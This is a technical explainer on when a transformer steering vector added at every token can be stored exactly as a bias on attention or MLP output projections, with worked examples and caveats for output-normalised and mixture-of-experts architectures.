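# Turning steering vectors into bias terms on attention and MLP output projections

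## What are the residual stream, a steering vector and a bias term?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes a language model's behavior when researchers add it to the model's internal state as the model runs. Such vectors can make a model answer in German, for example, or repeat fewer common misconceptions. Adding one usually requires extra code around the model. But if researchers add the same vector at every token (a word or piece of a word), always at the same strength, they can often store it in the model as a bias term, which is a constant that a linear layer adds to its output. This is called folding. Whether the folded model behaves like the steered one depends on where the vector is added and to which tokens.

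Many other models share the layout of Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the internals of language models, describes Llama, Qwen, Gemma and the documented GPT-style models as close relatives that all repeat attention and feed-forward layers around residual connections.

### One token through one layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries and goes through 32 layers, according to *Stream2LLM* (2026). Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls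 this running vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every later layer therefore receives whatever a layer adds, unless something subtracts it again.

Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the stream at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer begins by making a rescaled copy. Llama does this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$:

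$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}}\; g_i$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream, 4,096 in the example. (Real code also adds a tiny constant under the root, to avoid dividing by zero.) LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first; RMSNorm skips that step. Doubling $h$ leaves the result unchanged, but adding a constant vector to $h$ generally does not. So a steering vector survives the rescaling, although its share of the result shrinks wherever the stream is already large.

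RMSNorm is applied only to the copy of the residual stream that the sublayer reads. The stream itself stays unchanged until the sublayer's output is added to it. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the first Llama models, lists this placement as one of its changes from the original transformer, which normalised each sublayer's output. The placement makes it convenient to fold a steering vector into a bias term, because the sublayer's output is added to the stream without being rescaled.

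From the normalised copy, the attention sublayer computes a vector $z_o$, and a last linear map with matrix $W_o$ turns $z_o$ into an update of the right width. Programmers know this map as `o_proj`. The layer adds the update to the stream, makes a second normalised copy, this time of the new sum, and passes it to the MLP. There two matrices, `gate_proj` and `up_proj`, each expand the copy to a greater width. The first result goes through a smooth nonlinear function and then multiplies the second, entry by entry. Call the product $z_d$. A final matrix $W_d$, `down_proj` in the code, brings it back to width $d$, and the layer adds that to the stream as well. *Annotated LLama*, a commented version of the code that the company Hugging Face publishes for running Llama, has the steps in this order. In symbols:

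$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + W_o\, z_{o,t} + b_o$$

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + W_d\, z_{d,t} + b_d$$

Each layer has its own $W_o$, $W_d$, $b_o$ and $b_d$. The matrices $W_o$ and $W_d$ belong to the output projections, which are the last linear maps of the sublayers and the only parts of a layer that write to the stream. The terms $b_o$ and $b_d$ are the projections' biases. Llama leaves them out, so both are zero in an ordinary Llama model. Where it doesn't matter which sublayer is meant, the update is $Wz + b$. All the nonlinear steps, including RMSNorm, go into computing $z$, which leaves only a matrix multiplication and some addition.

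Attention has one more piece of structure that matters for steering. It consists of several heads running side by side (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and $z_o$ is their outputs laid end to end, 128 entries per head. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut $W_o$ into matching blocks of columns, one block $W_o^{(k)}$ for each head $k$, and then

$$W_o z_o = \sum_k W_o^{(k)} z_o^{(k)}.$$

Each head therefore makes a separate contribution to the stream. Some researchers add their steering vector to a single head's output, before $W_o$, so the vector passes through that head's block of $W_o$ before it reaches the stream.

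### Queries, keys, values and the cache

Inside a head, three linear maps turn the normalised copy at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, scales the results, and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has processed it. The software can therefore keep them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that each layer has its own cache.

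Generation with a cache has two phases. Raschka gives the example of the prompt "Time flies". In the first phase, prefill, the model processes both prompt tokens together and stores their keys and values at every layer. If it then picks "fast" as the next token, the second phase, decoding, begins, and the next call needs only that token as input. The model compares the query for "fast" with the stored keys of "Time" and "flies" and with its own key, and the cache grows by one entry. *Stream2LLM* puts the size of the cache at about 4 GB for a single 32,000-token request to Llama-3.1-8B.

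Because of the cache, steering only the prompt can also change the response. Suppose someone adds a vector to the stream in the middle of the model during prefill. Later layers compute the prompt's keys and values from the altered stream, the cache stores them, and every response token then attends to them. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) relies on this effect. It applies its vectors to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and stops when decoding begins. The vectors affect the response mainly by altering the cache.

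### How researchers make and apply a steering vector

The common recipe needs two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the stream at some chosen layer and token position, averages over each set and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

To steer the model, one replaces $h_t$ with $h_t + \alpha v$ at the chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the direction of $v$ depends on the two groups, on the positions where one reads the activations, and on how one normalises them. For example, to get a vector that makes models answer in German, Akar (2026) paired German questions and answers with their English counterparts and read the residual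 stream at the second-to-last token (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*).

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made an early steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered model went on to call the other person disgusting, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Contrastive activation addition, a method from later in 2023, averages over many pairs instead.

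Some direct evidence supports the averaging recipe. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered selected attention heads of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA towards truthful answers and compared several ways of finding the direction, each at its own best strength. Their score, which multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the direction from a trained classifier and 42.3% with the difference of means. This comparison covers one model and one benchmark, but three years later Akar still found no method with a clear advantage over the difference of means for the purposes of the thesis.

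Programmers usually apply the vector with a hook, a function attached to a part of the model that runs whenever that part produces output. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which hooks on the outputs of three layers add $\alpha v$ to the stream at every token position and every generation step. The hooks don't change the weights, so removing them restores the original model.

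Papers differ in which token positions they steer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses all-position steering, adding its vector at every token position in layer 40 of the model it studies. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced contrastive activation addition, uses response-only steering, adding its vector at "all and only token positions after the original prompt". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tried both, along with steering only the prompt or only its last token. On a Llama model, the highest strength in its experiments was 80 for response-only steering and 3 for all-position steering. An $\alpha$ from a response-only experiment is therefore a poor guide to the right value for all positions.

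### What a bias term is, and why anyone would fold

The bias term is the vector $b$ in $Wz + b$. It has one number for each entry of the output and is the same for every token in every prompt. For a square layer of width 4,096, Raschka counts about 16.8 million weights in the matrix and 4,096 values in the bias. Llama-style models omit biases from their attention and MLP layers because they have worked well without them. Raschka therefore considers the omission an empirical choice, not a mathematical requirement.

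Steering adds a constant vector regardless of the input. A bias term can do this, but the matrix $W$ cannot, because it always maps $z = 0$ to zero. Some other edits can be made in the matrix. For instance, replacing $W$ with $W - dd^\top W$ removes a direction $d$ from a sublayer's output (here $d$ is a vector of length one, not the width). *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) contrasts this edit with adding a constant offset, which it says "cannot be absorbed into weights". That is right if "weights" means the matrix and not the bias.

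Folding is useful mainly because it stores the edit in the model's checkpoint, the set of files that holds its parameters, so anyone who loads the checkpoint gets the edit. A hook is code separate from the model's weights. Anyone who wants the steered behaviour must install the right hook and run the model in software that lets them change the stream during every forward pass. Many deployed models run instead in a serving engine such as vLLM, which has its own implementation of the Llama layer. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) folds a broader class of edits, in which the added vector varies with the stream, and lists the benefits as no custom inference code, no hooks, and compatibility with existing serving software, file formats and tools for quantization (storing weights at lower precision). Llama-type checkpoints with biases already exist. The Llama code in vLLM has settings for attention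 and MLP biases, off by default, and its comments name published models that need the attention biases, such as Smaug-72B.

Folding a steering vector into a bias term mostly saves engineering work. It offers little speed advantage over adding the vector with a hook, because both take very little compute. A folded vector requires one vector addition, which is tiny next to a matrix multiplication with millions of weights. Li and colleagues, who stored their truthfulness edit in the biases of the attention output projections, put the overhead at close to zero however many heads they steered. Zhu and Khalili describe ordinary steering as also adding almost no overhead at inference time.

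An ordinary bias gives less control than a hook, however, because the layer adds it at the same strength to every token it processes, during both prefill and decoding. A hook can skip the prompt, use a different strength for each request, or stop halfway through an answer.

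## When does adding a vector at every token equal a bias change?

Take one token and one sublayer, whose output projection computes $Wz + b$. With a hook, the layer adds this update to the stream $h$ and the hook then adds $\alpha v$. In a folded model, $\alpha v$ is already in the bias. The stream comes out the same, because the order in which one adds vectors doesn't matter:

$$h + (Wz + b) + \alpha v \;=\; h + Wz + (b + \alpha v)$$

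The left side is the hook's output. The right side is the output of an ordinary projection with the new bias $b' = b + \alpha v$. In Llama, where $b = 0$, the new bias is $\alpha v$.

If the stream matches at this point for every token, every later sublayer receives the same input in both versions and computes the same update. The KV caches hold the same entries, and the model gives the next token the same probabilities. The results can differ only by rounding error in the last digits, because the hook and the bias add the same numbers in a different order and the computer rounds after each addition.

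Some researchers have treated the vector as a bias from the start. The 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes adding its steering vectors to the residual stream "as a bias term in the MLP outputs of a ...".

### An example with two tokens

Let the stream have three entries and $z$ two, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha = 2.$$

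The shift $\alpha v$ is then $(1, 0, -2)$, which is also the new bias $b'$.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the update, $h$ | (2, 1, 0) | (−1, 4, 3) |
| Input to the projection, $z$ | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Update without steering, $Wz$ | (1, 6, −2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Stream without steering, $h + Wz$ | (3, 7, −2) | (1, 4, 5) |
| Hook: $(h + Wz) + \alpha v$ | (4, 7, −4) | (2, 4, 3) |
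| Update with the new bias, $Wz + b'$ | (2, 6, −4) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Folded: $h + (Wz + b')$ | (4, 7, −4) | (2, 4, 3) |

The tokens have different streams and different updates, yet one bias works for both.

### Why the matrix can't do the same job

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write steering as a change to a linear layer's bias, $b \leftarrow b + m\,\Delta b$, where $m$ is the strength. This doesn't contradict the remark in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset can't go into the weights, because that remark holds only for weight matrices.

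The example shows what goes wrong with a matrix alone. There is a change to $W$ that gives both tokens the right shift:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/6 \\ 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

But a third token with $z = (3, 3)$, the sum of the other two, would receive $(2, 0, -4)$, twice the intended shift. For $\Delta W z = \alpha v$ to hold at every token, some fixed vector $u$ would have to satisfy $u \cdot z = 1$ at every token, so that one weighted sum of the entries of $z$ stayed constant whatever the text. Nothing in attention or the MLP guarantees that. A bias adds the same shift at every token because it acts as an extra matrix column whose input is always 1.

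Xu and colleagues are right if the bias counts as a parameter. But their equation describes the output of a single linear layer, and the residual stream is a sum of many outputs. The result carries over to the stream only if the transformer layer adds the projection's output unchanged. Gemma-2-9B, one of their two test models, normalises that output first, so in that model a bias on `down_proj` isn't the same as a vector added to the stream.

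### The conditions

Suppose a hook adds some vector $s_t$ at position $t$, which may depend on the position and on the text. For a bias to give the same stream, we need

$$h_t + Wz_t + b + s_t = h_t + Wz_t + b', \quad\text{so}\quad s_t = b' - b.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the token's position or the text. A bias therefore reproduces the steered stream if and only if the hook adds the same vector, at the same strength and the same place in the model, for every token of every input.

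This condition only restricts what the hook adds, so the effect on behaviour can still vary a lot from token to token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector was added at every token, but it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector gave about 75% of the accuracy gain.

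The identity also holds only if no nonlinear step comes between the projection and the stream, and Llama has none there. If a layer set negative entries of the update to zero before adding it, the hook and the bias would give different results. The third entry of token A's update is −2, so this layer would add 0. A hook would then lower that entry of the stream by 2. The bias would change −2 to −4, which the layer would also set to 0, so the steering would have no effect on that entry.

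Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that biases and steering vectors differ in another way, during training. They compare the gradients, meaning the derivatives that training uses to update a parameter. Let $g$ be the gradient at the stream. A steering vector with strength $\alpha$ then has gradient $\alpha g$. For a bias in the same layer they derive

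$$W^\top J_f^\top g,$$

where $f$ is a function that sits between the bias and the stream, and $J_f$ is the matrix of its derivatives. They conclude that the two training procedures explore different sets of vectors.

This seems to be a mistake for a vector and a bias at the same place in a Llama model. The bias is added after the multiplication by $W$, so the factor $W^\top$ shouldn't be there, and the derivatives listed in the proof multiply to $J_f^\top g$ without it. Llama also applies no function $f$ after an output projection, so the product is just $g$. The remaining factor $\alpha$ changes the size of the training steps but not their direction, as expected, because the stream depends only on the sum $b + \alpha v$. The gradients do differ between a bias on `o_proj` and a vector at the end of the layer, because the MLP lies between them.

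### Which bias to edit

To fold a vector, edit whatever wrote to the stream last before the point where the hook adds it.

| Where the hook adds $\alpha v$ | What to edit | First sublayer to receive the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | Every row of the embedding table: add $\alpha v$ | Attention in layer 1 |
| Between attention and MLP in layer $\ell$ | Bias of `o_proj` in layer $\ell$ | MLP in layer $\ell$ |
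| After the MLP in layer $\ell$ | Bias of `down_proj` in layer $\ell$ | Attention in layer $\ell + 1$ |

A vector added at the entrance of layer $\ell$, for $\ell$ above 1, becomes a bias on `down_proj` of layer $\ell - 1$. Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. Hugging Face's code counts layers from zero, and its `hidden_states[k]` is the stream entering layer $k$, so a vector added at that point becomes a bias on layer $k - 1$.

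The embedding table has no bias, and the model looks up one row per token, so the vector has to be added to every row. Some models use the same table again at the end to compute a score for each possible next token. In those models, the edit also adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the resulting probabilities.

The biases on `o_proj` and `down_proj` in the same layer are not interchangeable, even though both write to the same stream. Let $a$ be the stream after attention, and let $M(a)$ be the MLP's update, including the normalisation that comes first. With $\alpha v$ on `o_proj`, the stream leaves the layer as

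$$a + \alpha v + M(a + \alpha v).$$

With $\alpha v$ on `down_proj`, it leaves as

$$a + \alpha v + M(a).$$

The results differ by $M(a + \alpha v) - M(a)$, the MLP's response to the shift. This difference depends on $a$, so it varies from token to token and no constant can correct for it.

Sinii and colleagues measured how much the location of the addition matters. They trained a vector at the end of the second-to-last layer, then moved it, unchanged, to later points in the last layer. Between attention and the MLP, it kept over half of its gain on maths benchmarks in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the MLP, its effect was close to that of a vector trained for the last layer, which is weaker than the original. A new vector trained between attention and the MLP matched the original in both models, so that location is not inherently worse. A vector works best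 at the point it was made for, so it should be folded into a bias there.

Moving a vector a whole layer later is also only an approximation. In the Qwen model, the same researchers followed the shift from one steered layer through the layers above, comparing each token's shift with the average over all tokens. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later and fell in higher layers, but stayed above 0.3. The shift starts out the same for every token and gradually comes to vary between tokens, after which a bias can capture only the average.

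### Vectors at several layers

The same method works for vectors at several layers, with each vector folded at full strength into the bias for the place where it was added. The first edited layer receives the same residual stream in the hooked and folded models, so it passes the same stream to the next layer, and so on through the remaining layers. Later vectors don't need to be corrected for the effects of earlier ones, because the hooked model includes those effects too.

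Two steering vectors added at the same point in the model can be combined into one bias, $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$. Vectors for different layers need separate biases, because with a single bias the layers in between would receive the wrong residual stream.

One such bias per layer can change a model a great deal. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one constant vector for the end of every layer and kept all the original weights fixed. They call the vectors "layer-wise biases", and each could be stored as a bias on its layer's `down_proj`. Llama-3.1-8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 entries, which adds 131,072 parameters to its 8 billion. The training rewarded correct answers to maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model's accuracy rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when all the weights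 were trained. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy rose from 66% to 87% with either method.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also trained one vector per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, this time on example answers. The resulting model scored 86.6% on Winogrande, a test of common sense, about the same as full fine-tuning (86.4%). On GSM8K it scored 39.7%, compared with 44.0% for full fine-tuning. Constant vectors seem to be enough for some tasks but not others.

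### A shift at the input of a linear layer

So far the vector has gone into the output of a linear layer. One can also shift a linear layer's input, and that too amounts to a bias. If the layer computes $Wx + b$ and $x$ becomes $x + v$, then

$$W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv),$$

so the new bias is $b + Wv$.

Adding a bias to an input projection has a narrower effect than adding a vector to the residual stream. Each Llama layer has five matrices that take normalised copies of the stream as input: `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj` in attention, and `gate_proj` and `up_proj` in the MLP. A bias of $Wv$ on `q_proj` shifts only that layer's queries, while the keys and values still come from the unshifted copy. The stream bypasses the sublayer through the residual connection, so it never contains $v$, and the changed queries affect later layers only through the attention output.

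In a 32-layer model, a single bias on `down_proj` in layer 15 exactly reproduces a vector added at the end of that layer. Imitating the vector with biases on the matrices that read the residual stream would take 85 biases, five in each of the 17 later layers, plus one on the final output matrix. The result would still be inexact, because RMSNorm turns a constant shift of the stream into one that varies from token to token in the normalized copy those matrices read.

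The bias is $Wv$ when the hook adds its vector $v$ to the normalised copy, after RMSNorm. Folding in a shift of the copy that attention uses takes three biases, one each for the queries, keys and values. *DISCO* (2025) steers all three directly by adding vectors to the outputs of their projections, so its vectors can be used as biases without multiplying them by $W$.

*DISCO* also includes a proof that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. The shift adds the same number to all of a query's scores, and that number cancels when the head converts the scores to weights. This requires the shift to be the same at every position when the head compares queries with keys. A bias on Llama's `k_proj` does not meet this requirement, because Llama rotates the keys after the projection by an angle that depends on position.

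By contrast, a constant shift of the values reaches the stream. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, adding $c$ to every value in head $k$ also adds $c$ to their weighted average, and the output projection maps this shift to $W_o^{(k)} c$. A bias on the values is therefore equivalent to a bias on `o_proj`. *BEFT* (2025) and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* both contain this derivation. Li and colleagues used the same blocks of $W_o$ to store their edits to head outputs.

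The equivalence doesn't always work in reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 attention heads share eight sets of values, so a value bias has only 1,024 entries and can't produce every 4,096-entry bias on `o_proj`.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a practical case in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second-to-last-layer vector lost part of its gain when it skipped the last attention sublayer, and adding it to the input of a single head's value projection recovered the loss. Attention's contribution there was nearly constant, so a bias could have supplied it.

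### Edits that no constant bias reproduces

Several common edits add a different shift to different tokens, and a bias can't reproduce them.

The simplest case where a bias doesn't match steering is when the vector is added at only some positions, such as the last token of the prompt or the tokens of the response. The shift is then $\alpha v$ at those positions and zero at the others. If token A in the example belonged to the prompt and token B to the response, a response-only hook would leave A at $(3, 7, -2)$, while the bias would move it to $(4, 7, -4)$. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) adds a vector to Llama-3.1-8B in one layer, at the answer position only. The rate at which the model defers to a cue in the prompt rose from 18% to 87% with a vector at layer 12, while a random vector had no effect. A bias on `down_proj` would also have shifted every token of the prompt, including the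 cue, so it would not have been the same experiment.

In attention, too, it matters whether every token is steered. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) analyses a single attention head. Adding $\gamma r$ to every token the head attends to shifts its output by exactly $\gamma W_V r$, where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix. If only some of those tokens are steered, the shift through the values is proportional to the attention they receive, so tokens with 20% of the attention produce 20% of the shift. Steering also changes the attention scores, and therefore that percentage.

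A second group of edits makes the shift depend on the input. A hook might steer only when a classifier detects a certain topic, or more strongly when the stream contains little of the desired direction. Adila and colleagues train small adapters of the form

$$h \rightarrow h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h),$$

where $\phi$ is either a nonlinear function or no function at all. The added vector changes with $h$, so it isn't a constant.

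Editing the matrix $W_d$ doesn't reproduce such an adapter either. As Adila and colleagues point out, the edit changes what the MLP adds to the stream but not what the stream already contained, whereas the adapter acts on both together. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the layer's full output, so the part that editing $W_d$ can't change is large. For the same reason, they distinguish an adapter on the MLP's output from one on the stream after the addition. This distinction doesn't matter for a constant vector $v$, because adding $v$ just before or just after the addition gives the same sum. Zhu and Khalili do fold some input-dependent edits, but a constant bias alone can't represent them.

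Some methods restore the stream's original length after adding the vector, so that steering changes only its direction:

$$h' = r\,(h + \alpha v), \qquad r = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert}$$

The total shift is $(r - 1)h + r\alpha v$, which depends on $h$ both directly and through $r$. In the example, where $h$ now stands for the stream after the update, token A has length 7.87 before steering and 9 after. Restoring its original length gives a total shift of $(0.50, -0.88, -1.50)$. Steering shortens token B, so restoring its length scales it up, and its total shift is $(1.41, 0.81, -1.39)$. The second entry of the shift is negative for token A and positive for token B, although the second entry of $v$ is zero.

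Folding such an edit without the restoration causes only a small error at first. RMSNorm removes differences in length, so the next sublayer receives practically the same input and computes the same update. The error then grows because the two versions add this update to streams of different lengths.

Finally, a bias can't remove a direction $d$ from the stream, because the required shift, $-d\,(d^\top h)$, depends on how much of $d$ the stream contains at each token. Removing $d$ means editing the weight matrices instead, but changing one $W$ to $W - dd^\top W$ removes $d$ only from what that sublayer writes. To keep $d$ out of the stream altogether, one has to edit everything that writes to it, which *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* lists as the embedding table and the `o_proj` and `down_proj` matrices. Any biases on these projections must also change, from $b$ to $b - dd^\top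 b$, or they will add some of $d$ back at every token. The order of edits matters when one also folds a steering vector into a bias, because removing $d$ afterward also removes the part of that vector along $d$.

Wu and colleagues use a variant that removes the direction $d$ only from tokens where $d^\top h > 0$. Neither a bias nor a change to an output matrix can reproduce this, because whether the edit applies depends on the sign of $d^\top h$.

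## Which architectures break or change the rule?

Llama adds the output of `o_proj` or `down_proj` to the stream unchanged. Some other models multiply that output by a factor first. Let $\lambda_t$ be the factor at token $t$. A model with $\alpha v$ in the bias then computes

$$h_t + \lambda_t\,(Wz_t + b + \alpha v) = h_t + \lambda_t\,(Wz_t + b) + \lambda_t\,\alpha v,$$

so the token receives $\lambda_t\,\alpha v$ instead of $\alpha v$. If the factor has the same known value $\lambda$ for every token, storing $\alpha v/\lambda$ makes the folded model exact again. If it varies from token to token, no bias gives the right shift.

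### Models that normalise a sublayer's output

According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its open models of that name, each sublayer applies RMSNorm to both its input and its output. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the next generation, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists GLM-4 9B as another example. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises only the output. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, say they moved the norm there to make training more stable. In all these models a sublayer changes the stream to

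$$h_t + g \odot \frac{Wz_t + b}{\text{rms}(Wz_t + b)},$$

where $\text{rms}$ is the root mean square, $g$ is the norm's learned gain and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor is now $g/\text{rms}(Wz_t + b)$. It differs between tokens, and changing the bias changes it again.

Tokens A and B from the earlier example show the effect. The bias is again $(1, 0, -2)$, and all gains are 1.

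| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the projection, no bias | (1, 6, −2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Root mean square | 3.697 | 1.633 |
| Added to the stream, no bias | (0.271, 1.623, −0.541) | (1.225, 0, 1.225) |
| Output of the projection, with bias | (2, 6, −4) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Root mean square | 4.320 | 1.732 |
| Added to the stream, with bias | (0.463, 1.389, −0.926) | (1.732, 0, 0) |
| Actual shift | (0.192, −0.234, −0.385) | (0.507, 0, −1.225) |

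Both tokens should have received $(1, 0, -2)$. Instead, token B's third entry changes about three times as much as token A's, and token A's second entry changes even though the vector is zero there.

A larger bias doesn't solve this. The norm fixes the size of what the sublayer adds, so a larger bias shrinks the sublayer's own update. With ten times the bias, token A's projection output is $(11, 6, -22)$ and the layer adds $(0.753, 0.410, -1.505)$. The second entry, which the steering vector was not meant to change, drops from 1.623 to 0.410. As the bias grows further, the layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, regardless of what attention or the MLP computed.

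Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the effect of these norms in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which places them as OLMo 2 does. The analysis split the stream's movement along a refusal-related direction into contributions from the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs. When the calculation left out the output norms, the contributions added up to 3.05 times the true total. Multiplying each one by its token's $g/\text{rms}$ brought the ratio to 0.9999. A raw bias in this model would therefore probably be much too weak after the norm. Tripling it would be only a rough correction, because 3.05 is a total over many layers and the factor varies with both layer and token.

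The exact solution is a bias after the norm:

$$h_t + \text{RMSNorm}(Wz_t) + \beta, \qquad \beta = \alpha v.$$

LayerNorm usually has a bias of this kind, but Walsh and colleagues specify RMSNorm without one. Adding the bias would require changing the model's code, and the checkpoint would then no longer run in standard software. Keeping it compatible with that software was the main reason to fold the steering vector into a bias.

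OLMo 2 allows a partial workaround because its sublayers read the stream without normalising it first. One can add a bias of $\alpha Wv$ to each of the five matrices $W$ that read the stream in every later layer, instead of changing the stream itself. Each matrix then produces exactly what it would have produced from $h + \alpha v$. The only mismatch is at the final RMSNorm, whose input lacks $\alpha v$. In Gemma 2, as in Llama, the norms on the sublayers' inputs would make this workaround inexact throughout.

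Parameter names can mislead anyone checking a model for output norms. OLMo 2 and 3 use `post_attention_layernorm` for the norm on the attention output, but Hugging Face's Llama code uses the same name for the norm on the MLP input. The name to look for is `post_feedforward_layernorm`, which Reblitz-Richardson's code uses to detect models with output norms. Computing the factor for Gemma 2 also requires adding 1 to the stored gain $\gamma$, because the model multiplies by $1 + \gamma$ (*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, 2025).

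The original transformer applies the norm to the residual stream itself. *LayerRoPE* contrasts this arrangement, $\text{Norm}(x + f(x))$, with OLMo 2's $x + \text{Norm}(f(x))$. In the original arrangement, a steering vector added just before the norm goes into the output projection's bias, and one added just after the norm goes into the LayerNorm's bias.

Some models also rescale the stream by a known constant. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, does this to stop the stream from growing with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the stream after the $n$-th sublayer as

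$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,u_n,$$

where $u_n$ is the sublayer's output. To shift $x_n$ by $\alpha v$, one has to shift $u_n$ by $\sqrt n\,\alpha v$. At the fortieth sublayer, the stored vector would be about 6.3 times as long as the original. This correction would be enough if $u_n$ came straight from a linear layer, but Beam normalises each sublayer's output first, so the longer vector would still need a bias after the norm.

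### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and gives each a weight $w_i$, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. If every expert's `down_proj` has the bias $\alpha v$, the update is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(W_i z_i + \alpha v) = \sum_i w_i W_i z_i + \alpha v \sum_i w_i.$$

The factor $\lambda_t$ is the sum of the chosen experts' routing weights. If these weights sum to one, the token receives exactly $\alpha v$, whichever experts the router picks.

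Chen and Yao (2026) write in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* that nearly all modern implementations divide the chosen experts' probabilities by their sum, so the resulting weights add up to one. Their main test model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 256 experts per layer and picks eight for each token. Before the division, those eight probabilities add up to an average of only 0.182 for Wikipedia text and 0.170 for code. Without the division, a bias on every expert would deliver less than a fifth of the intended vector on average, and the fraction would vary from token to token.

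Chen and Yao also mention GLM-style models, which multiply the weights by a fixed number after the division. Dividing each expert's bias by that number corrects for this. If the number were 2.5, each bias would be $0.4\,\alpha v$.

All the experts need the bias, because the router could pick any of them. A layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts and a stream width of 2,048, so it needs 256 copies of the same vector, or 524,288 numbers. The router may also have its own biases. Beam, for example, adds "expert biases" to the router's scores to spread tokens evenly across experts. These are separate from `down_proj` and can't hold a steering vector.

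The fold can also stop being exact if someone later changes the routing. A common way to save compute is to use fewer experts and divide each one's probability by their sum, so the weights still sum to one and the folded vector keeps its full strength. Chen and Yao propose dividing by the total probability of a larger group of experts instead, because this preserves more of the model's accuracy. With six experts and the total for the top sixteen, their weights summed to 0.592 on average. A vector folded into the experts would lose about 40% of its strength, and the loss would vary between tokens.

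Many of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token. If the layer adds this expert's output at full strength, a single bias on its `down_proj` reproduces the steering vector exactly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, however, multiplies the shared expert's output by a gate computed from the token. Chen and Yao measured an average gate of 0.178 in layers with ordinary attention, 0.151 in layers with linear attention, which needs less compute, and 0.405 in the last layer. A bias on this expert would therefore be weak and uneven. In this model the vector belongs only on the 256 routed experts, because putting it on the shared expert as well would add a gated portion of $\alpha v$ on top of the full $\alpha v$.

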